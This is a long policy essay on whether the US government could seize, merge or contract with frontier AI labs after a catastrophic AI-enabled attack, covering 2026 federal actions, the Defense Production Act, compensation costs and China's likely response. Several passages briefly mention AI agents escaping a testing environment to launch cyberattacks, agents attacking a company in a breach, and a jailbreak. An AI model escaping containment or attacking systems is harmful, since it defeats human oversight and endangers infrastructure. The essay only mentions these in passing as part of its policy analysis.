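On September 29 Trump brought executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to the White House to sign an accord. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It would in effect let the industry police itself, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

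Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal policy on AI. (He had ordered the executive branch to call AI "super intelligence" on the day of the accord.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

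*The Task Force Is Real* (The White Rabbit Report, 2026) describes a charter, obtained by Politico, that gives the Force 120 days to report on risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for models, and overregulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027, though the charter allows an extension. The Force has no power over the labs, but it could matter a great deal after an attack, because a president who wants options within hours will probably ask the officials who have just spent months writing them down. Those options are more likely to treat AI as a security problem because an intelligence chief leads the group, though the instruction to look at overregulation makes that less likely.

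The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of October 13 and announced it on November 5. This one deals directly with misuse by coordinating cases against foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other crimes, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also advises on laws that would support innovation "without burdensome regulation". Attorney General Todd Blanche said that American innovators would continue to power the technology's development, as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). So, at least before any disaster, the department plans to prosecute people who misuse AI and leave development with the companies.

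### The companies plan for the day after

On October 9, Axios reported that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were also privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic incident. The scenarios mostly involve a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water, according to a summary in Digital Trends. The attack could come from agents that escape a testing environment or from criminals using publicly available models. Several insiders expected a major incident within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its exercises explore possibilities without treating them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

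The executives expect the public to turn against AI and its best-known leaders, Altman and Dario Amodei. They think serious regulation has little chance of passing now, but they want to be ready to brief Congress before it writes a law in anger. Anthropic's draft bill, which it took to Congress the same month, looks like part of the same effort.

The responses the executives are preparing for include a pause in advanced development, a ban on superintelligence and a compulsory kill switch for advanced systems. A kill switch has the most support in both parties, although experts doubt that every system could have one. The list does not include a government takeover, which the executives may consider unlikely or may not want to suggest.

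### The November outages

For a few days in November, it looked as though the scenario might be happening. Microsoft's email services failed on Thursday, November 12. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs nationwide for four and a half hours, the longest halt since September 11, 2001. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had problems on Monday, and Apple and the NSA on Tuesday. Hawley said that if this was a coincidence, it was "like the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

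Officials and companies gave a separate cause for each failure. Microsoft blamed a software defect that had been in its network since July and said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were involved. The FAA blamed overloaded telecommunications equipment, and its head said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" (IBTimes UK, *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, 2026). On November 18 Clayton told a House committee that the disruptions were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, 2026).

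Some people did not believe the White House's denial. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*, Rajiv Garg, a business professor at Emory University, saw no public proof of a link but thought there had to be one, and the head of a hosting company said a cyberattack was possible. The commentator Zvi made fun of the constant assurances that each new incident was not a cyberattack.

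AI did contribute indirectly to at least one of the failures. Clayton said the NSA's trouble came from installing a fix for a security hole that somebody had discovered with AI a month earlier. He added that many organizations were rushing to upgrade, and their systems were not always coming back as expected. An AI system that finds holes faster than engineers can safely repair them can cause outages even without an attack, but voters seem very unlikely to demand a takeover of OpenAI over such outages.

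Trump said, "Things like that happen. It's fine." The government held a hearing and took no new control over any lab. The episode suggests that an administration has reason to play down AI's role in a disaster, because admitting it would lead people to ask why officials had relied on voluntary promises. After a real attack with a disputed cause, a president who prefers light regulation could deny AI's role for some time.

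Another scare came in early December, over advances in breaking encryption. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, three federal security offices issued a joint statement, and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to new encryption methods.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that within days they had at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, with two Senate races and 25 House races still undecided. Novak expects them to investigate the technology companies' dealings with Trump when they take their seats in January.

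Democrats will not be able to override a Trump veto on their own. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and even if Democrats won every undecided race they would have 56 and 277. A law giving the government command of the labs would therefore need either Trump's signature or a good many Republican votes, though a massacre might well lead to both.

Congress will also have a detailed proposal from the industry. The law Amodei proposed on November 30 would let the government block dangerous models, and it would have government agencies or licensed independent organizations test every frontier model. Outside experts would work inside each lab with the same access as its employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These measures would give the state far more authority than it had in 2026.

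### Steps toward a takeover, or a preference for lighter measures?

| Event in 2026 | What prompted it | What the government used | Control over labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | Anthropic's limits on military use | Its power as a customer | Formal, but only over contracts |
| Limited release of Mythos | A model's hacking ability | A request | Improvised |
| Order of June 2 | Concern about new models | An offer of early testing | Voluntary |
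| Fable 5 | A reported jailbreak | Export controls | Formal, through an improvised process |
| Talk of public shares | Wish to share the profits | Nothing yet | None |
| Hugging Face breach | Agents that attacked a company | Inquiries in Congress | None |
| White House accord | Growing alarm about AI | Signed promises | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Need for coordination | A task force | None |
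| November outages | Failures with disputed causes | A hearing | None |

One can read these events as steady movement toward a takeover. According to the Cairo Review, formal nationalization is not close, but each dispute gives agencies a reason to seek more power. The first half of the year fits this reading well. In about four months, the government went from arguing over a contract to deciding who could use a lab's best model.

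The second half, that control is growing steadily, fits the events badly. If it were true, the Hugging Face breach should have led to a response at least as strong as the June directive. Instead it led to inquiries and then to an unenforceable accord. The clearer legal authority that The Cairo Review predicted after Fable 5 had not arrived by early December. Some informal control may have grown unseen, since a phone call from the White House leaves no public record, but nothing in the record suggests that officials wanted to run a lab.

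The evidence better supports the other reading, that Washington repeatedly chose lighter measures. But those measures seemed to be enough because the harm was small. Nobody needed to seize Anthropic over a jailbreak that it could deal with in 18 days, so the government's restraint is weak evidence of how it would act after 3,000 deaths. All of these decisions also came from one administration, so they are not independent tests.

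Trump also does not object to state ownership in principle, as the 41 stakes his administration has taken in companies make clear, but he has avoided new regulation. After an attack, he might therefore find a deal with a frightened chief executive easier to accept than a licensing law. For example, Intel's chief executive handed over a tenth of the company within days of facing demands for his resignation. A stake of that size would not be a takeover, but a lab in much deeper trouble might have to give up more.

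Officials would still probably respond to an attack first with another letter like the one of June 12, and they would have little reason to try anything more complicated until they knew whether that letter had worked.

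## Could the US government take over or merge the labs?

The US government needs no new law or staff to order a lab to switch off a model, as Anthropic was ordered to do in June, but it would probably need both to take control of a lab. To take over OpenAI or Anthropic, a president would have to find a legal power to do so, pay the owners, and keep the lab working well enough to justify the takeover. Under the law as of early December 2026, the president could demand much of what a lab produces but probably could not take the lab itself. Congress could change that within weeks of an attack, but it would have more trouble making the researchers stay.

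### What the Defense Production Act allows

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic during their dispute over military use. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The threat led lawyers to examine what the government could do to an AI lab under the DPA, a law written for steel mills and tank factories.

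Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates the Defense Production Act's strong powers from its doubtful ones. The government can certainly require a company to fill the government's order before anyone else's, and agencies do this regularly, including for software. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War but has barely used the allocation power since, so nobody knows how broadly courts would let the government use it.

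Much depends on whether the government wants something the lab already makes. Claude without the usage limits in Anthropic's contract might count as the same product on different terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government in that case. A Claude retrained to remove its safeguards looks more like a new product, and federal regulations by default let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. Courts have also become skeptical when officials claim sweeping powers based on vague wording, and the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on those grounds.

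The Defense Production Act would be poorly suited to the aftermath of a terrorist attack, because Congress designed it for shortages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense before using the priority and allocation powers. A model that helped terrorists is dangerous because it is too widely available. Computing power is scarce, however, so a government AI project could use the Act to get chips and data center time.

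The Act's provision for *voluntary agreements* matters more for a merger. Competitors who plan together normally risk antitrust suits, but the Act gives them a legal defense if they do so under an agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. In June 2026 Trump used the provision to let munitions makers cooperate. In a memorandum quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, he found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the arrangement took nine months to develop. AI labs could share security work, or perhaps even a training run, on the same basis, but only if they agreed to.

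The Defense Production Act (DPA) does not let the government take a company. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the labs under the DPA would need the expired power.

The rest of the Act was still in force in early December 2026, but most of it was about to expire. The original expiry date was September 30, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap funding law, moved it to December 11. Trump signed the stopgap on September 2, according to The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the programs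 it extended. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress either to settle the programs that expire on December 11 or to extend them again. The Act could lapse, as it did from October to November 2025. The section on voluntary agreements would stay in force because it is among the few that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

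A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. That restriction would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, but it would hardly restrain a president after a massacre, because he could declare a national emergency the same day.

Officials can also use the Act as a threat. In November 2026, Hegseth and his deputy reportedly considered using it to bring Jensen Huang back as Nvidia's chief executive after he resigned. The Act gives the president no power to choose a company's chief executive, but according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*, the government could have made Nvidia shift production to less profitable military work until its board gave in. A Pentagon official denied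 any such discussion, according to HuffPost Greece's summary of the *Washington Post* report. The board reinstated Huang anyway. A lab whose model had just helped kill thousands of people would find this sort of pressure much harder to resist.

### Truman and the steel mills

The leading case on seizing companies without Congress's permission is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills under federal orders. The DPA still contained its requisition power at the time, but the administration thought the procedure was too slow, so Truman relied on his general authority as president and commander in chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6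 to 3, on June 2.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority and wrote a separate opinion that judges still use. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
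3. The action goes against what Congress has expressed or implied that it wants. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set other procedures for such disputes and had declined in 1947 to include seizure among them.

If a president seized Anthropic on his own authority right after an attack, he would argue that he was acting in the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied him the power, because no law mentions seizing AI labs. Anthropic's lawyers would answer that Congress once gave presidents a power to requisition property and then let it expire. An attack by a foreign state would strengthen the president's case, since courts tend to defer to him on defense. But the Supreme Court ruled against Truman when he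 seized steel mills during the Korean War.

The Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a company's plant if the company fails to fill certain government orders for goods the armed forces need. The law covers "articles or materials", and a court might not accept that a model running on somebody else's servers is either. A lab could also avoid seizure by filling the order.

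If the government lost in court, the ruling might matter less than it did in 1952. Truman held the steel mills for most of eight weeks, and the owners got them back intact when he lost. If the government held an AI lab for that long, officials could copy its models and learn how they were trained. A judge could order the government to delete the copies, but the officials would still know the training methods.

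### What Congress could authorize after an attack

A statute would put the president in the strongest of Jackson's categories of presidential power. Congress could revive the requisition power, or give the government temporary command with an end date, as it did with the railroads. It could also require a license for the largest training runs and grant only one. The airport security law came ten weeks after September 11, so a law to take over the labs within two or three months of a catastrophe would not be unusually fast.

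Even much lighter control probably needs legislation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the DPA and export controls among the most promising existing authorities for tracking and licensing frontier models, but concludes that a robust system would almost certainly require a new law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also argue that the authority must come from Congress. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its parameters, and that classifying AI research would be a *prior restraint*, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts rarely allow. If a law merged the labs, the part that took their models would therefore be easier to defend in court than any part that restricted what their researchers could say.

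In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department and direct the department to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. Senator Blackburn's draft contains the same wording. The clause would not give anyone the power to nationalize anything. Its trigger is superintelligence, although the testing program would also study the risk that terrorists or foreign adversaries use AI as a weapon.

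S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day its sponsors introduced it. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the bill as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from February 2026. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill's disclosure requirement would do more to prepare for a takeover than its clause about nationalization. Developers would have to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model parameters on request, or pay at least $1 million for every day they refused. The government would then have copies of the best released models before any crisis. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence, welcomes the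 reference to nationalization as a sign that the senators take the danger seriously, but criticizes the bill for requiring no disclosure before a lab trains a model or uses it internally.

### What the owners would be owed

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay *just compensation* when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would have paid at the time. Shareholders from friendly countries have the same right to compensation. Trade secrets also count as property, as the Supreme Court recognized in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over a pesticide maker's confidential data. If a law made OpenAI share its training methods with Anthropic, the government might therefore have to compensate OpenAI even if it took no shares.

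Buying Anthropic alone would cost about $2 trillion at the valuation of its November 2026 share sale. That is about 1.9 times the $1.07 trillion defense spending bill that, according to Defense Daily, House appropriators had proposed for the 2027 fiscal year. If OpenAI were worth only half as much as Anthropic, buying both would cost $3 trillion, or 2.8 times the proposed bill, and the government would still not have Google DeepMind. The Pentagon's entire 2027 request for DPA funding, about $30.4 billion, would buy about 1.5% of Anthropic.

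Buying Anthropic has become much more expensive for the government. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) called it a $380 billion company in February. Nine months later, the price was more than five times as high.

An attack could lower the price the government would have to pay to take over a lab. If lawsuits and lost customers wiped out three-quarters of Anthropic's value, the government would owe about $500 billion, less than half a year of defense spending. Courts would probably ignore any fall in value caused by the threat of seizure, so officials could not lower the price that way. If the lab needed a rescue, the government could demand shares in return, as it did in 2008 when it took nearly 80% of the insurer AIG in exchange for an emergency loan.

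The government could also rent a lab, as it rented the railroads. A 10% annual return on $2 trillion would be $200 billion, about a fifth of the proposed defense bill. But unlike railroad track, which lasts for decades, a lab would lose most of its value if the government kept it for two years and let its models fall behind. The owners would then sue for the loss.

Regulation looks cheap by comparison. The government normally owes no compensation when it restricts how a company uses property that the company keeps, unless the restriction is so severe that it amounts to a taking. A ban on selling dangerous capabilities to unvetted customers would cost taxpayers very little.

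### What a takeover would have to acquire

The model is the easiest part of a lab to take. Its parameters are files, and a few cooperative engineers could quickly hand over a copy. But in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, expects a seized model to fall behind the best closed models within three months and perhaps behind what hobbyists can run at home within a year. A government that wanted to stay ahead would also need the means to build the next model.

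To run the labs, the government would need computing power, which the labs mostly rent. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle own much of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Seizing Anthropic would give the government Anthropic's contracts with these companies, including the payments owed, but not the chips. As jhallard notes, labs have promised to buy computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, on the assumption that investors would keep funding them. The government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to get capacity from the cloud companies directly. jhallard estimates that moving an existing data center to a new user could take weeks, while new chip orders take months or years. Google DeepMind would be difficult to take over for other reasons. It is a division of a company that also runs a search engine and a cloud business, and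 its headquarters are in London, where an American seizure order has no force.

The researchers are the hardest part of a lab to acquire, since the government cannot make them work. According to jhallard, a lab's place at the frontier depends on a handful of specialists, many of them already rich, who know things that nobody has written down. California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Meta offered star researchers tens of millions of dollars but, when jhallard wrote in early 2026, still had not caught up with the leading American labs.

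In jhallard's scenario, the government forces one lab to produce a version of its model without certain safeguards. The staff comply but work more slowly. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with safety researchers who object to the job. Investors get nervous, and the lab can no longer raise the money it owes for computing power. The government offers guarantees and asks for board seats in return. Classified work then divides the employees into those with security clearances and those without. By the end, the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier, and customers have moved to its competitors.

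This is one insider's thought experiment, and it assumes that only one lab is under pressure. If the government took over every American lab at once, a researcher who quit could not join a domestic competitor and would have to go abroad, retire or do something else. Many AI researchers might also want to help after a massacre, just as physicists moved to Los Alamos because they feared Hitler. The researchers' enthusiasm might not last if the government used the project mainly to build weapons.

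Foreign researchers would be a problem even if morale were excellent. Full security clearances normally require US citizenship, and many lab employees are not citizens. A secret project would have to exclude them, grant them exceptions, or naturalize them quickly. Anyone excluded could take their knowledge to a lab in another country.

Customers pay for much of the labs' computing and, where they allow it, their use provides data for improving the next model. If businesses left a nationalized lab because they distrusted the government or found the service slow, Congress would have to replace the lost revenue every year. TSA workers' missed paychecks during government shutdowns suggest that this funding would be unreliable.

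### Seizure, a joint venture or contracts

A government that wanted control of the labs could buy or seize them, direct them to form a joint venture, or bind each by contract. The costs in the table are based on the figures above, and the speeds are rough judgments.

| Route | Legal basis | Cost to the government | Time after an attack | Could it produce one project? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase or seizure | A new law, for anything lasting | Perhaps $3 trillion for two labs, less if their value collapses | Two or three months for a law, then a year or more to combine the teams | Yes, if enough staff stay |
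| Joint venture | A voluntary agreement under the DPA, and a new law to keep others out | Mostly running costs | Several months to agree, then perhaps a year to work as one | Yes, and it is the likeliest way |
| Contracts | Ordinary purchasing law and priority orders | The price of the service | Days or weeks | No |

A joint venture avoids the worst problems of seizure. Shareholders keep their shares, employees stay at their companies, and the labs continue to serve customers. The munitions agreement took nine months to arrange, but a frightened government could move faster. The labs would have reasons to cooperate, because after an attack they would want protection from lawsuits and permission to keep operating, and the government could offer both to labs that joined.

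However, pooling the labs' work would not create a single project. Companies outside the venture could still train frontier models, and some researchers would probably leave to start new ones. Stopping them would require a new law. A president in a hurry might try to avoid needing one by using the DPA to allocate every large computing cluster to the venture, so that outsiders could not train frontier models. That would extend an almost untested power to a whole industry, and the companies that lost their computing power would sue within days.

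Contracts cannot merge the labs, but they might make a merger unnecessary. They can give the armed forces priority access, secure versions of a model and engineers to adapt it, and require background checks and guarded buildings in return. One reply in the discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might control the labs, argues that the government can meet its security goals with little or no ownership, so it is unclear what benefit of owning a lab would justify the legal and political trouble. The reply adds that policymakers mostly think about current threats, while people who expect full nationalization are usually thinking about superintelligence. If officials came to expect superintelligence within a year, they might decide that a contract with a supplier gave them too little control over it.

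The argument for contracts is strong for this kind of attack, but the government would also need rules about who else may use the models, because a purchasing contract does little to restrict a lab's other customers. Congress could pass such rules faster than it could settle a $2 trillion purchase of the labs.

Competition between the labs also helps the government as a buyer. According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic was isolated when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February because other leading companies had reportedly already accepted them for unclassified work. Merging the labs would leave the government with no alternative supplier if the researchers there refused.

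## Would a national project leave one leader in the world?

Suppose that Congress acts after an attack, and one organization ends up doing all frontier AI development in the United States. It would still face Chinese labs that American law doesn't reach, spies who want to copy its models, and foreign governments that may try to sabotage it. A unipolar outcome would require the project to get so far ahead that no other country could match or resist it. Merging the American labs would not guarantee that lead, and government control might not even produce a merger.

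### From government control to a single project

Some people think a merger is bound to happen eventually, so governments should start designing a good one now. An appendix to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disputes this. (Forethought is a research organization that studies how the world could prepare for very capable AI.)

The simplest argument that a single AI project is inevitable is that training runs keep getting more expensive, so perhaps only one organization will be able to afford them. Forethought replies that rising costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. If training costs $100 billion and the whole market is worth $250 billion, two equal projects take in $125 billion each, while a third would push all of them into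 loss. Competition may also produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending, and antitrust law works against monopolies. But that legal protection would be weak after an attack, because the government can set antitrust law aside, as it did for the railroads in 1917.

One lab might also win outright if it automated its AI research before the others, because its models could then improve so quickly that its competitors could no longer compete. Forethought is very concerned about this but thinks a government could prevent it. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its models. The government could also make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell competitors the parameters of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips). After a mass-casualty attack,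 officials would find it hard to defend selling parameters, since each sale would create another copy that terrorists could steal.

Others expect the government to merge the labs because AGI matters so much to national security. Forethought considers a merger plausible and agrees that officials will want to be heavily involved, but points out that they can use defense contracts and public-private partnerships without merging the labs. Preventing the next terrorist attack does not obviously require a merger either.

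### What the labs would gain by pooling their computers

A merger could lengthen the American lead mainly by pooling computing power. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose three equal labs merge and put all their training hardware into one run, which can then be three times as large as any of them could have managed alone. Without the merger, each lab would have reached that size anyway after *t* years, where 5^*t* = 3. Taking natural logarithms gives

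*t* = ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 1.10 / 1.61 ≈ 0.68 years,

or about eight months of growth.

Merging the teams, software and security rules takes time. If it delays the next frontier model by six months, the United States ends up about two months ahead of where it would have been without the merger, but if the delay is 12 months, it ends up about four months behind. These delays are assumptions, and they may be too short for a hostile takeover.

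The gain depends on how many labs merge and how fast training would have grown without them merging.

| Equal labs that merge | Gain if training compute grows 5× a year | Gain if it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 21 months |

The slower rate is included because growth in training compute may slow. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5 times a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, pooling would be worth more, because each lab would take longer to triple its compute alone.

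The calculation omits several factors. Labs need hardware to serve their customers, and a merged project could not easily use computers at distant sites for a single training run. According to Epoch AI, media reports indicate that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, not for training runs or serving users. A merged project could avoid duplicating experiments, but it would have fewer independent teams testing different ideas. The government might add hardware from elsewhere, since Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top labs.

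Pooling also gives the project a one-time gain, while any extra bureaucracy would keep slowing it down. If the merged project improved its models 10% more slowly than the separate labs would have, it would lose more than a month of progress every year, erasing a two-month gain in less than two years.

A merger caused by a terrorist attack would probably be slower than one caused by fear of China. Its officials would have orders to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, so they would spend the early months vetting staff, securing buildings and restricting use. But those restrictions could also slow any Chinese developers who rely on distilling American models.

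### How far ahead the United States is

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough guide to the American lead, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. That gap is similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open-weight models were further behind in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

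The true American lead could be longer, because US labs withhold some models and developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. It could be shorter if Chinese labs have better unreleased models. But if the lead is anywhere near four to seven months, a badly run merger could erase it.

Open-weight models also make dominance harder to achieve. A government with enough chips but no frontier lab can download a model that was close to the frontier a few months ago and adapt it for its army or spies.

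### What Beijing would do

China does not seem to be racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see neither secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race nor public behavior that suggests a rush. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story that China is racing is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also warn that China may feel it has to race if Americans keep telling this story.

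An American project would be much stronger evidence of a race than talk is. Forethought thinks merging Western labs might lead China to merge its own, perhaps more quickly and efficiently. The American lead would then stay the same or shrink.

Beijing already has many of the tools it would need for a national project of its own. The Cairo Review describes a "strategic exoskeleton" around private Chinese labs. The government is pressing state-owned companies to invest in computing and to work with others on open-source AI. China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan covers government purchases of computing services, leasing of computing power, and a national system to monitor computing capacity and direct it to users. A lab that needs state-controlled chips has a strong reason to follow official guidance, even if it is privately owned.

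The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harsher measures under any of these conditions:

- A lab becomes indispensable but resists guidance, especially on military or security matters.
- A model contributes to a serious attack, unrest or a political scandal.
- A war or crisis, for example over Taiwan, threatens China's access to computing power.
- US or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms that have other incentives.
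- Labs escape official control by using foreign clouds, offshore computers or foreign investors.

It suggests that an American breakthrough may be the most important trigger for Beijing to take over China's AI labs, so a successful US project could prompt a takeover. Even then, Chinese officials would probably start by tightening their controls, for example by expanding the Communist Party's presence inside the companies and requiring them to give the government access. This could give China most of the benefits of a merger without the disruption of a seizure. However, the controls could become so heavy that experiments slow down and talented people leave.

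If the US government took over AI development and moved every frontier researcher to a guarded site, Chinese officials might not believe that its only purpose was to prevent terrorism. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and Anthropic's placement of engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security.

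### Theft and the Manhattan trap

A US project that kept its secrets could be in more danger than one that leaked. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as many supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If Chinese spies can steal the project's work, China keeps up with little effort. If they can't, China may decide it has to attack before the project finishes.

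The United States could avoid this trap if China did not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be little reason to race China to it. The United States could also try to hide the project, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could conceal the construction, the electricity use and the movements of so many researchers. China might also hold off if it thought it could win, but the race would have to be very close, with no comfortable lead for the United States.

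The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, despite Groves's strict rules about who could know what. An AI project would have a similar problem, since spies can still recruit insiders through bribery, blackmail and ideology. Forethought thinks merging the labs would leave fewer security systems to defend and bring more government help, but would also make the project a more tempting target. A very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate labs did. Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which has skilled spies and would try harder. Keeping models from terrorists would be valuable after an attack, but it would not make the United States dominant.

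### Sabotage

Rivals could also damage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state that tries to monopolize advanced AI should expect rivals to sabotage its efforts. They call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. A rival would start by spying. It might then secretly sabotage training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on the data centers' power or cooling, and, if all else failed, bomb the data centers.

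They think a single American project would be easy to find and hard to defend. Satellites could see it, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Putting the data centers underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site while workers were still building it.

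Rendall and colleagues are less sure that this threat would stop anyone. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Yet a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), argues that good security could make deterrence dangerously unstable, because if hackers and spies could no longer get in, rivals would have only missiles left to threaten with.

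Sabotage looks more likely to delay a project than to stop it for good. But if the American lead is only a few months, a rival might catch up by spoiling one long training run. China could also slow the project from outside the United States by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, a weapon that looked decisive, for about four years. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

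The Soviet Union defied the United States throughout the four years of the American nuclear monopoly. It tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The American arsenal was small at first, the Soviet army was a serious threat to Western Europe, and few Americans wanted another world war. Still, some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

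Those four years were about 7 to 12 times as long as the lead that Epoch AI's figures suggest for AI. So being first does not guarantee dominance, even with a powerful weapon and several years to use it. But the comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike an atomic bomb, may be able to design a better successor.

### How a short lead could become decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues consider what would happen if AI did all AI research. They imagine a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which its owner copies 10,000 times. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

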